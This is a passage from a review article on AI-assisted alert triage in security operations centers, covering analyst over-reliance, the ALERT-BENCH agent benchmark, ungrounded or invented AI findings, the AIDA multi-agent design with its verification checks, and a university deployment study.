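| Agent's recall | Misses per 100 malicious emails, with the agent | Misses per 100 malicious emails, without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25.6 | 17.6 |
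| 80% | 18.8 | 17.8 |
| 90% | 15.4 | 17.9 |
| 100% | 12.0 | 18.0 |

Microsoft's own estimate of about 80% recall is just under the break-even point of 83%. But the break-even figure is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on the six-point gain for correctly flagged emails, which was not statistically significant. If the true gain were ten points, the break-even recall would be 74%. If it were two points, the break-even recall would be 94%, and if there were no gain, assistance could never reduce misses, however good the agent. The harm from wrong clearances is better established than the gain from correct flags.

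The same method works for any triage system. If g is the fall in the analysts' miss rate on attacks that the AI flags, and h is the rise in their miss rate on attacks that it wrongly clears, the break-even recall is h / (h + g). A newer agent's recall may be well above the break-even value, but h may rise too, because analysts who almost never see the agent make a mistake may check its verdicts less. A SOC should therefore measure h again after an upgrade.

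### The Cloud Security Alliance study

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) presents much more favourable results. The Alliance, an industry body, compared analysts who used Dropzone AI's investigation platform with analysts who worked manually. The assisted analysts were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate. Dropzone AI is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, although the Alliance states in its press release that the company had no influence on the content (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

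The study took place in July and August 2025. The Alliance randomly assigned 148 participants to one of the two groups, and everyone investigated the same two alerts. One concerned public access to files stored on Amazon's cloud service, and the other a series of failed logins to a Microsoft account system. To be accurate, a participant had to judge correctly whether the case needed further action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives the results:

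| Alert | Accurate with AI | Accurate without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | 97% | 68% | 29 points |
| Failed logins | 85% | 63% | 22 points |

The "22–29%" is therefore a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the assisted analysts were right 43% and 35% more often. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual group's accuracy as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the differences to 11 and 4 points. Only the Alliance's figures match the 22–29% range, so Virtualization Review's are probably wrong.

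Neither the press release nor the Alliance's article mentions the platform giving wrong advice, so the results are best read as showing the benefit of correct advice. They can't be compared with Bono's finding on wrong clearances. A system could produce similar results and still lead analysts to miss attacks whenever its advice was wrong.

The assisted and manual groups both rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, but about a third of the manual group's answers were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in this study. Virtualization Review argues that the assisted analysts weren't over-reliant because they were no more confident than the manual group, but an analyst who has accepted a wrong verdict may feel just as sure.

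The two alerts are also not typical of first-tier triage. According to Dropzone AI's *CSA Benchmark Study First Proof of AI's Real Impact in the SOC*, both had already passed an initial check, and the Alliance's report describes such cases as ones where people must "validate a malicious finding". If both alerts required action, a participant who answered "yes" without reading them would have scored 100%. In that case, the study measured something close to recall on two cases and included no harmless alerts to measure false escalations.

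The Alliance also reports that AI reduced the effects of fatigue. It scored each investigation on seven expected steps, and the score fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the manual group and by 16% in the assisted group. But two alerts are too few to be a good test of fatigue, and the second may have been harder to document. The platform did help analysts keep their investigations more complete, but the study can't show that it did so by reducing the effects of fatigue.

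### Earlier trials and time savings

Microsoft's first trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, are now mainly of historical interest. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (2024), Edelman, Bono and colleagues tested 149 novices in October 2023 and 147 professionals the following winter. Participants answered questions about two simulated attacks and summarized one incident.

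| | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Score without Copilot, out of 15 | 7.15 | 9.07 |
| Score with Copilot, out of 15 | 9.67 | 9.74 |
| Gain in accuracy | 35% | 7% |
| Time saved at equal accuracy | 26% | 23% |

Copilot helped novices much more than professionals, who had less room to improve. On one task, choosing how to respond to the attack, professionals were 26% slower with Copilot, possibly because it took more than 20 seconds to open. As in the phishing trial, the researchers excluded people with very low scores, here anyone who did worse than random guessing. They also acknowledge that the tasks closely matched what Copilot could do. No task required participants to decide whether an alert was real, and the researchers planted no wrong answers.

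The scoring of the summaries shows how a trial can fail to measure an AI system's mistakes. Security experts listed 15 key facts, and a language model counted how many each summary contained. Professionals with Copilot included 6.95 on average, and those without it included 4.67. Participants could paste in Copilot's own summary, and Edelman and colleagues note that they didn't ask the grading model to look for unsupported claims. A summary with seven key facts and three invented claims would therefore have scored higher on content than one with five key facts and no invented claims.

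These trials are also a reason to distrust users' own estimates of time saved. Novices with Copilot thought that it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the control group took only five minutes longer. Edelman and colleagues point out that part of the gap between these two figures arose because many people in the control group gave up. The same caution applies to Banstola and colleagues' estimate that their AI assistant saved its heaviest users 30–50% of the time per ticket, because they compared measured times with the analysts' own reports of how long manual work took. They also found that analysts overwhelmingly used the assistant's results in their closing reports when the output was easy to verify, which is evidence of acceptance but not of accuracy.

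### Does assistance hurt on hard tasks?

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, suggest that AI advice might do more harm on difficult alerts, where it is more likely to be wrong. They gave six security tasks of varying difficulty to 11 master's students who worked without AI and 10 who could use any language model. The assisted students did better on the easy and medium tasks. On the hard ones, the researchers report that unassisted students with high scores for psychological resilience sometimes did better than their assisted peers.

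This is weak evidence that AI makes people worse at hard tasks. The groups were small, the researchers didn't randomly assign students to them, and the assisted students did well on most of the hard questions too. Their answers were inconsistent on only one, about the right use of threat intelligence sharing. The paper's text and chart also conflict on another hard task, where students matched defences to threats. According to the text, assisted students often applied redundancy, such as backup systems, to the wrong threats. But the chart shows all of them matching redundancy to ransomware, which the text describes as a good fit.

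The same chart does show the assisted students' answers converging. For two of the four defences, every assisted student chose the same threat, while the unassisted students chose several different ones. The shared answers happened to be reasonable, but the assisted students could have agreed on a wrong answer just as uniformly. If a SOC has a second analyst check the first one's work, and both consult the same model, the second analyst may catch few of the first one's errors.

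Analysts don't always ask AI for a verdict. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, studied 3,090 queries that 45 SOC analysts sent to language models over ten months. The analysts used the models on demand to make sense of evidence and gather context. An analyst who asks what a command does may still form an independent opinion of the alert, so the effect of a ready-made verdict in Bono's trial may not apply here.

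### Testing a SOC's own analysts

A SOC can run a smaller version of the phishing trial on stored alerts, where a planted wrong verdict can't let a real attack through:

1. Collect alerts with reliable reference labels that the analysts haven't seen, and divide them into two sets of similar difficulty.
2. Have half of the analysts judge the first set with the AI system and the second set without it. The other half do the opposite. Differences in skill between analysts and in difficulty between sets then largely cancel out. Within each half, some analysts should start with the AI and others without it, in case they get tired or improve with practice.
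3. Use the system's real mistakes wherever there are enough of them, because planted ones may be easier to spot. Most of its verdicts should still be correct, or the analysts will learn to distrust it.
4. Present the alerts in the same order with and without the AI, so that the order can't be mistaken for an effect of the verdict.
5. Calculate the analysts' miss rate separately for attacks that the system flagged and attacks that it wrongly cleared. Then combine the two according to the system's recall on the SOC's own alerts, as in the break-even calculation.

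A small team can detect strong over-reliance this way. If 12 analysts each judged five wrongly cleared attacks with the AI and five without it, they would make 60 judgements of each kind. At the error rates in Bono's trial, they would miss about 28 attacks with the AI and 10 without it, a difference too large to be due to chance. Reliably detecting a benefit as small as the six-point gain on correctly flagged emails would take roughly 550 judgements of each kind, or about 46 per analyst. Few SOCs will have that many well-labelled attacks, so most will be able to detect over-reliance long before they can show that the AI helps analysts catch more attacks.

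## How confident verdicts without evidence arise and what they cost

In Microsoft's phishing trial, the planted mistakes came with explanations that belonged to other emails. Language models also produce mismatches like this on their own. They write fluent text whether or not the records support it, so a verdict based on no evidence can read just like one based on a thorough search. An ungrounded verdict is a verdict or stated finding that the retrieved records do not support.

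### Four faults

| Fault | What the records contain | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | Nothing that matches the finding | A false escalation, or a closure for a made-up reason |
| Real evidence attached to the wrong machine | A true fact about something else | An error in either direction |
| Empty search read as proof of safety | Possibly an attack that the search didn't cover | A missed attack |
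| Right verdict with a false reason | Support for the verdict, but not for the reason given | No error now, but a misleading precedent |

In a university SOC, the AI assistant deployed by Banstola and colleagues included an invented subdomain in a draft report. A signature had fired on a domain-name pattern used for tunnels, which make a private computer reachable from the internet. The draft listed a specific tunnel subdomain as suspicious, but that subdomain appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It looked like every other finding in the draft, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the domain had come from. Banstola and colleagues recorded one such invention in 108 tickets, but they did not test the assistant's accuracy independently, so there may have been others.

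In another case at the same SOC, the assistant attached real evidence to the wrong machine. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless public service that tells computers their internet address. The signature fired because infostealers, which are programs that steal passwords and other data, use such services to report a victim's address. As documentation, the alert linked to VirusTotal's page on one infostealer, identified by its hash (a string calculated from a file's contents). Nothing connected that file to the computer, but the assistant looked up the hash, reported the malware as if it were on the computer, and wrote that the traffic matched its behaviour. The same draft stated that no matching process events had turned up on the computer. The analyst closed the ticket as benign.

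The hash was real and belonged to malware, so checking the hash alone would not have caught this mistake. Catching it required checking which machine the evidence came from. The mix-up caused a false alarm here, but it could also hide an attack. If an infected laptop's network address has since been reassigned to another laptop, an agent that searches by address may examine the wrong laptop, find it clean and close the alert.

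A search can return nothing because nothing happened, or because it covered the wrong hour, the wrong user name or a machine that sends no logs. A search can also be too narrow. In a test by Tsegai and colleagues, an attacker tried many different paths on a web server. The researchers' agents searched for one path that occurred only once, found only the original alert, and closed it. A broader search could have revealed the rest of the attack.

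A false reason is harder to notice when the verdict is right. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar fault in a model's summary of a closed incident at Google. According to the summary, the team closed the ticket because no action was needed. According to the closing note, they closed it because they lacked supporting data. The summary was right that the ticket was closed, but it presented an inconclusive investigation as a finding that nothing was wrong.

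A false reason for a correct verdict can cause errors later. Suppose an agent correctly closes an alert about a large overnight transfer but attributes the transfer to the nightly backup, when it was a one-off migration. The next time that machine sends out a lot of data, whoever triages the alert can wrongly close it by citing the earlier ticket. A test that scores only verdicts counts the first closure as a success. People make this mistake too, as the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' exercise did.

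### Five ways to organise an investigation

Tsegai and colleagues (October 2026) built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to study how agents go wrong when they have to find their own evidence. They replayed four days of recorded logs, containing ordinary activity and a multi-stage attack, through a live SIEM. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 were attack-related. The reference labels came from the dataset's record of the attack, which the agents couldn't see. Each agent received one alert, searched the SIEM, and had to escalate or close the alert.

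Every agent used GPT-4.1 with the same search tools. The five designs differed in how they organised the investigation. Some of the counts below follow from the published rates and totals:

| Design | How it works | Attack-related alerts closed, of 225 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 1,022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides in one pass | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
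| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates and decides, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) | Investigates and decides, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest design, Direct-Prompt, missed the fewest attacks and raised the fewest false alarms. It also used the fewest tokens, about 5,100 per alert. CoVe used 33,400 and did worst on both measures. Self-Consistency used 28,000 and missed 31 more attacks than Direct-Prompt. A majority vote removes occasional errors but keeps any error that most of the runs make.

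The logs usually contained enough to justify an escalation. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five designs. A system that escalated whenever any of the designs did would therefore have had a recall of 88%, but it would also have made 143 false escalations. Tsegai and colleagues also looked for alerts that were impossible to judge from their own text, because a harmless log line was identical apart from its time and process number, and found three.

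### What an empty search is worth

Some investigations of attack-related alerts found no records at all. The agents closed most of those alerts:

| Design | Attacks closed when no search found records | Attacks closed when at least one search did |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69 of 70 (98.6%) | 47 of 155 (30.3%) |
| Self-Refine | 50 of 52 (96.2%) | 65 of 173 (37.6%) |
| Direct-Prompt | 44 of 55 (80.0%) | 47 of 170 (27.6%) |

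The empty results may not have caused the closures, since attacks that leave few traces may be harder to recognise anyway. But ReAct and Direct-Prompt performed similarly on the 120 attacks for which both found records, escalating 79 and 85 respectively. ReAct's searches came back empty more often, which helps to explain why its extra searching didn't help.

An empty search is evidence of safety only if harmless alerts produce one more often than attacks do. Suppose a search finds nothing for 90% of harmless alerts and 50% of attack-related ones. At a base rate of 1%, the chance that an alert is attack-related after an empty search is:

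0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.9) = 0.56%

The search has roughly halved the estimated risk. If it is equally likely to find nothing for both kinds of alert, the estimate stays at 1% because the search provides no evidence either way.

In ALERT-BENCH, searches that found nothing gave almost no information about whether an alert was an attack. Across the five designs, the agents closed 1,148 alerts without retrieving a single record, and 211 of those closures (18.4%) were missed attacks. Attack-related alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing the same number of alerts at random would have missed about as many attacks.

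A SOC could easily overlook this problem in its own records, because closure reliability looks high whenever attacks are rare.

Further searching often led to worse verdicts. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. An experienced analyst might take two empty results as a sign of a badly chosen search term. None of the five designs had a step for checking whether the searches had covered enough. Four of them found fewer records, on average, before closing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

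The agents also had no option to answer "can't tell", which the models in Eilertsen and colleagues' test often did when they had only a summary of the logs. With that option, the agents might have requested help on some of the ALERT-BENCH alerts they closed, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test this in these five designs.

Empty searches account for only some of the missed attacks. In 391 of the 602 across the five designs, the agent had found at least some records and closed the alert anyway.

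### Why self-review made decisions worse

A natural remedy is to have the model check its own work. Self-Refine and CoVe both do this, and in both cases the decisions were better before the check:

| | Self-Refine | CoVe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that the review repaired | 16 of 117 (14%) | 25 of 120 (21%) |
| Right decisions that the review broke | 79 of 1,130 (7%) | 132 of 1,127 (12%) |
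| Attacks caught, before and after | 116, then 110 | 121, then 67 |
| Harmless alerts escalated, before and after | 8, then 65 | 16, then 69 |

Both reviews overturned wrong decisions at about twice the rate of right ones. But more than nine in ten decisions were right to begin with, so even a low rate of mistaken reversals added more errors than the reviews corrected. With that base rate, a review would have to overturn wrong decisions at more than nine times the rate of right ones to break even.

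The two reviews also changed verdicts in different ways. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, nearly all of which were false alarms. About half of CoVe's changes turned escalations into closures, and it caught 54 fewer attacks overall. Neither result suggests that a second review simply makes a system more careful.

In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record, so the model had only reinterpreted what it already had. Tsegai and colleagues blame the shared context, because the model reviews its verdict while it can still see the reasoning that led to it. They therefore gave the review to separate agents in AIDA, the system they designed after this study. Buyers whose vendor advertises self-checking should ask how many correct decisions the check reverses, as well as how many wrong ones it corrects.

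### An older model and mostly one kind of attack

The miss rates from ALERT-BENCH are a poor estimate of what a current product would miss. GPT-4.1 was about a year and a half old when the study appeared, and newer models may choose better searches or interpret searches that return nothing more cautiously. Each design also judged each alert only once, so the study didn't measure how consistently a design would repeat its mistakes.

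The attacks also varied little in type. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 220 came from web scanning, in which the attacker requests many pages to see what exists or to find weaknesses in WordPress, a common website system. Three came from scans for other services, and two from an attacker gaining higher privileges. Scans are often failed attempts or preparation, and a SOC that doesn't count failed attempts as attacks might close many of these alerts on purpose.

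A fixed instruction to escalate every alert from two detection rules for failed web requests would have beaten all five designs on this sample. Those rules raised 220 of the attack-related alerts and none of the harmless ones, so the instruction would have missed five attack-related alerts and caused no false alarms. Nobody could have known that in advance, and the result wouldn't hold on a network where ordinary visitors also trigger those rules. But it means the sample is a better test of how agents handle evidence than of whether a SOC needs an agent.

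Any SOC can check its own system for the same weakness if it has a set of attack-related alerts with reliable labels and a log of every search. It can then compare how often the system closes these alerts after finding nothing with how often it closes them after finding something.

### Mistakes in Google's incident summaries

ALERT-BENCH scores only the decision, so it can't show how often the stated reasons are false. Kramer and colleagues' study of incident summaries gives a better idea, although summarising comes after triage. The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, summarise analysts' investigation notes for 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023. The notes already contained all the facts the model needed, so it didn't have to search for anything.

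Eighteen Google security analysts took part in the study. In its first experiment, 15 of them compared the model's summaries with the original human ones, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). Their reasons show where the model was weak:

| Reason given | Against the AI summary | Against the human summary |
|---|---|---|
| Missing important details | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
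| Factual errors | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |

Analysts judged the human summaries incomplete slightly more often than the model's, but they cited factual errors in the model's summaries about ten times as often as in the human ones. Several analysts judged each incident, so the counts can include the same error more than once. They may also be too low, because nobody asked the analysts to list every mistake.

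Several of the errors match the four faults. One summary included a made-up claim that the team was working with a manufacturer. Another gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. A third implied that security software had blocked malware before it could run, when the first stage had run and only the second was blocked. An analyst who relied on that summary might not look for what the first stage had done.

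The prompt may have contributed. It asked for two or three sentences without technical words, which makes it hard to include technical details. It also asked what was being done to resolve the incident and what the next steps were, which may have led the model to invent ongoing work. The prompt also told the model to stick to facts and make no assumptions, but this wasn't enough.

In a second experiment, analysts edited 75 of the drafts and reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 44 (59%). Two other analysts compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries and preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%). This is good evidence that a checked draft can be better than a summary written during a busy shift, but weaker evidence that the checking caught every error, because the comparison measured preference rather than the number of errors left.

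### What practitioners report

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, who rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks they were shown, above invented information. Some had learned from experience that a model's explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong. One security engineer's observation suggests that asking a model for reasons may even increase trust in a wrong verdict.

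A SOC manager described a model that kept flagging backups as possible data theft because they were large, encrypted and ran at night. This error differs from the four faults because the records were real and belonged to the right machines, and the transfers did look like theft. The model lacked the backup schedule. About half of the participants blamed mistakes on missing context like this, but the university's hash case shows that a model can also go wrong when it has the relevant facts.

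The same manager expected reviews to disappear gradually as people who trust a model in daily life find that it also works in the SOC, skip one review because that is easier, and then keep skipping. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output. The real number may be higher, since Thurner and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated how carefully they check.

The SANS Institute's 2026 AI survey of 536 people suggests that wrong guidance is common. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times. In the survey, 63% also reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use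 by Security Teams Surges* puts that share at 45% a year earlier.

These figures are not error rates. Twenty wrong answers in a year would be 0.4% of 5,000 questions but 20% of 100. Respondents also can't report wrong answers they didn't notice. The rise from 45% to 63% doesn't show that the tools got worse, because active use rose from 50% to 78% over the same period, and more users will run into more problems.

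For some practitioners, the main drawback is the time it takes to check the AI's output. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Many posters reported working faster with AI tools, but unreliable output and the effort of verifying it sharply limited how much independence they gave the tools. The researchers couldn't confirm the posters' jobs, and people with strong opinions may post more often.

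### When assistance loses time

Banstola and colleagues point out that automation defeats its purpose if checking the result takes longer than doing the work by hand. The full condition also has to include reading the result and redoing the cases where it turns out to be unusable. Let M be the time an analyst needs without assistance, R the time to read the system's report, C the time to check it, and p the share of alerts that the analyst has to redo from the beginning. Assistance saves time if:

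R + C + p × M < M

With ten minutes of manual work per alert, two systems that look quite similar can have opposite effects:

| | Reading | Checking | Expected rework | Total | Compared with 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence is easy to check | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 15% of 10 = 1.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | Saves 3.5 minutes |
| Evidence is hard to check | 1 minute | 8 minutes | 20% of 10 = 2 minutes | 11 minutes | Loses 1 minute |
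| Nobody checks | 1 minute | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 1 minute | Saves 9 minutes |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from checking rather than rework. The second system produces unusable results only slightly more often, but each report takes twice as long to verify. If checking takes four minutes, assistance would still save time with up to half of the alerts needing rework, but at eight minutes that limit drops to 10%.

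The overloaded SOC described earlier, which has 140 analyst-hours a day and opens 840 alerts, could open about 1,290 with the first system but only about 760 with the second. A slow check therefore also leads to missed attacks, because analysts leave more alerts unopened.

Invented findings create a lot of work even when they are rare. An analyst who knows that one report in a hundred contains an invention, but not which one, has to check all hundred. One of the Google analysts said that a correct summary worked very well, but that one with invented facts took longer to fix than writing a new one, because of the extra fact-checking.

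Kramer and colleagues measured the total time directly and found that editing a draft took an average of 250 seconds, compared with 310 for writing from scratch. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.208), and its 95% interval runs from editing being about half a minute slower to about two and a half minutes faster. Both times include reading an unfamiliar incident, which may have hidden part of the benefit. An analyst who had just investigated the incident would also spot errors faster.

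The last row of the table seems to show the best result only because nobody checks for mistakes, so the team finds none and does no rework. The team would miss every attack that the system wrongly cleared.

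## Building verification into each decision

Software can do much of the checking that analysts would otherwise do. For every verdict, a program can check within seconds whether a record exists, which machine it came from and whether a search ran. That leaves analysts more time for questions that require knowledge of the organisation.

The cheapest checks come first:

| Check | Who does it | Fault it catches |
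|---|---|---|
| 1. Every stated finding points to a stored record | Ordinary software | An invented finding |
| 2. The record concerns the right machine and time | Ordinary software | Real evidence attached to the wrong machine |
| 3. The required searches ran, and their logs were arriving | Ordinary software | An empty search read as proof of safety |
| 4. A separate reviewer challenges the verdict | A second model or a person | A conclusion or reason that the records don't support |
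| 5. Closing needs stronger evidence than escalating | A fixed rule | An alert closed only because nothing turned up |
| 6. An analyst inspects the evidence | An analyst | A mistake that takes local knowledge to notice |

If a verdict fails any of the first three checks, the system should search again or give the alert to an analyst as unfinished.

### One alert through the six checks

Banstola and colleagues reproduce a real alert from July 2026. A device on the university's network had connected to the kind of web address that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, assigns to tunnels. A student may open a tunnel to show someone a project, and an attacker may open one to control an infected machine. The AI assistant might propose closing the alert because the device is a student's laptop, no suspicious program ran on it, and students often use tunnels.

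In the first check, software looks up the search result behind each reason and checks whether the names, addresses and times in the report appear there. This would have caught the tunnel subdomain that the university's assistant once invented. The software can't judge a phrase such as "consistent with normal use", so the reviewer has to.

The claim that the device is a student's laptop depends on a log of which device held each network address and when. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, an earlier account of the same assistant by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, gives an example in which the alert used Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) but the address log used US Eastern time. The July connection was at 14:01 UTC, which is 10:01 Eastern time. Searching the address log for 14:01 would find whichever device had the address four hours later. The second check therefore converts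 both times to the same zone and confirms that the laptop held the address at the time of the connection.

The third check tests the claim that no suspicious program ran. The SOC needs a list of required searches for each type of alert, so that the agent can't choose which ones to leave out. Software then confirms that each search ran and that the laptop was sending the relevant logs at the time. A student's own laptop may send no logs, in which case an empty result means "no data". One of the university's analysts noticed a similar fault manually: the assistant had found nothing in Microsoft Defender, a security product, because it had searched only one of the log tables.

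The reviewer in the fourth check receives the records and the proposed verdict. It objects that only the third reason is left, and that this reason applies to tunnels in general. Under the fifth check, that reason alone isn't enough to close the alert. Confirmation from the laptop's owner would be enough, as would a record of a known development tool opening the tunnel. Without either, the alert goes to an analyst.

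The analyst sees the connection, the owner and the gap in the logs, and can ask the student. At the university, analysts closed 15 tunnel alerts as benign after the assistant called them uncertain, because they knew such tunnels were common there. That knowledge is useful, but it is only a base rate, and an analyst who relies on it alone will also close the alert about an attacker's tunnel.

### How AIDA divides the work

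AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues designed after their ALERT-BENCH study, builds several of these checks into an automated investigation. It has three agents, all of which used GPT-4.1 in the main test, and one component without a language model:

1. The investigator (called the "Strategist") reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
2. The executor, which is ordinary software, runs each search and writes the outcome to a shared record called the ledger. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed. The system can add entries to the ledger but never change or delete them.
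3. The investigator commits to a proposed verdict and cites the ledger entries that support it.
4. The challenger (the "Adversary") receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are in the ledger, then looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict or names evidence that is missing. It can't run searches.
5. The judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence. It either decides or asks for another round of searches, up to a maximum of three rounds.

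The judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of malicious activity. It can close one only with evidence that the activity was harmless, or after a search complete enough to justify closing. If an alert meets neither standard after the last round, the judge still has to decide, so a SOC that adopts this design should make escalation the default.

In one example, the investigator proposed escalating an alert because the same mail account had seven logins in three minutes. The challenger objected that the ledger contained no failed logins and none from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert.

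On the 1,247 alerts from the earlier study, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack-related ones (3.1%). Direct-Prompt, the best of the five earlier designs, missed 91 (40.4%). AIDA escalated 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, 12 of them wrongly. This is close to the minimum for this sample, because 18.0% of the alerts were attack-related. If 1% of alerts were attack-related, the same error rates would produce about 213 escalations per 10,000 alerts, 97 of them attack-related.

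### What reduced the misses

The challenger and the judge reduced false escalations from 43 to 12, but they did not cause the fall in missed attacks. All 31 verdicts they changed were wrong escalations of harmless alerts, so the investigator's proposals had missed only seven attacks even before their review. They also never requested another round of searches in this test.

The investigator's instructions are a more likely explanation. They tell it to try other search terms when results are sparse, and they warn that an empty search is not evidence of safety. The investigator averaged 4.8 searches before proposing to close an alert and 2.3 before proposing to escalate one, and it found at least one record for every attack-related alert.

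Tsegai and colleagues also removed parts of AIDA and tested each version on 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attack-related. The counts below follow from the published rates:

| Version | Attacks missed | False escalations | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| No judge (the challenger decides) | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| No challenger | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
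| Full AIDA | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Removing the judge lowered F1 from 0.952 to 0.895, the only statistically significant difference from the full system. F1 fell because false escalations rose from one to nine, even though the version without a judge missed one fewer attack. This is evidence that a challenger shouldn't also make the final decision, but the benefit of having a challenger at all remains unproven.

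The full system cost about 11 cents per alert, or $327 a day for 3,000 alerts. The investigator alone used less than a fifth of the tokens, so a SOC could reasonably start with just the investigator and add the judge if false escalations become a problem.

### Tests on familiar data

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to failures on the same 1,247 alerts they then tested it on, so the result is probably too favourable. They refined its instructions on 170 separate alerts, but these came from the same four days of logs. According to one instruction, the alert itself may contain the only sign of a scanning attack. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 web-scanning alerts, but only one of the other five attack-related alerts.

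A second test used a different attack from the same family of datasets. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack-related alerts, with a 95% interval from 76% to 99%, and made two false escalations among 317 harmless alerts. This is better evidence, though the test was small. In the one missed attack, the web-server case described earlier, the challenger and the judge agreed to close the alert because they saw only what the investigator's narrow search had found. A list of required searches could address this weakness in the design by catching this kind of mistake.

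AIDA's accuracy also depends on the model it uses. When five openly available models were tested in place of GPT-4.1, its F1 ranged from 0.10 to 0.95. The small Qwen3.5 9B scored highest, while the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 39% of attacks. A SOC can't assume that the published results will hold for the model it plans to use.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find vulnerabilities in code using notes from an analysis tool, some of which they had deliberately made false. When the notes were falsely reassuring, telling the models to treat reassuring notes as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. On new code, the same instruction raised accuracy only from 38% to 45%, a gain that could be due to chance.

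### Why reassuring claims need a separate check

Liu and Gao's main finding helps explain why an AI reviewer may approve a wrong closure. They compared false assurances (notes that a safety check exists when it is missing) with false alarms (notes that a check is missing when it exists). False assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, whereas false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy.

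One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim in a separate step, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could find most of the errors, but without the separate step it usually didn't check reassuring notes for them.

The researchers then gave the model the results of this separate step, with the refuted claims marked. On 300 new pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the model's accuracy when given false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. In earlier tests, marking the refuted claims helped more than hiding them.

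In alert triage, "the nightly backup explains this transfer" is the same kind of claim as "this safety check exists" in code review, although the two tasks differ. A triage system should check the backup claim against the backup schedule in a separate step, before the reviewer considers the verdict.

### The university deployment

Banstola and colleagues studied what happens when analysts do the final check. Two doctoral researchers worked as first-tier analysts in a university security operations center (SOC) during 14 months of fieldwork and built an AI assistant to fit the team's existing workflow. The assistant searched the logs, looked up addresses in outside services and drafted a report in the SOC's usual format. It could read data but not change anything or close a ticket. Other analysts could use it during the last four months, and the study covers 108 of their tickets.

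At first, the assistant reported its lookups as text. Analysts were reluctant to rely on it even when the text was correct, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. They used it on only three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then had ordinary software open the page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot, as analysts did in their own reports. In the last four weeks of the study, 47.9% of the SOC's tickets went through the assistant.

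The screenshots probably contributed to this growth, but the researchers also revised the report layout, and analysts wrote their own instructions for the assistant. A screenshot makes checking faster because the language model can't invent the image. But it proves only what the page showed, and the page may be unrelated to the machine in the alert.

Analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text in 98 of the 108 closing reports (91%). The three heaviest users estimated that it saved them 30–50% of their time:

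| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the assistant | Own estimate of manual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine cases, 20–30 for complex ones |

The measured times include interruptions, so they may be longer than the work itself took. The third analyst may have saved or lost time, depending on how many of the 19 tickets were complex.

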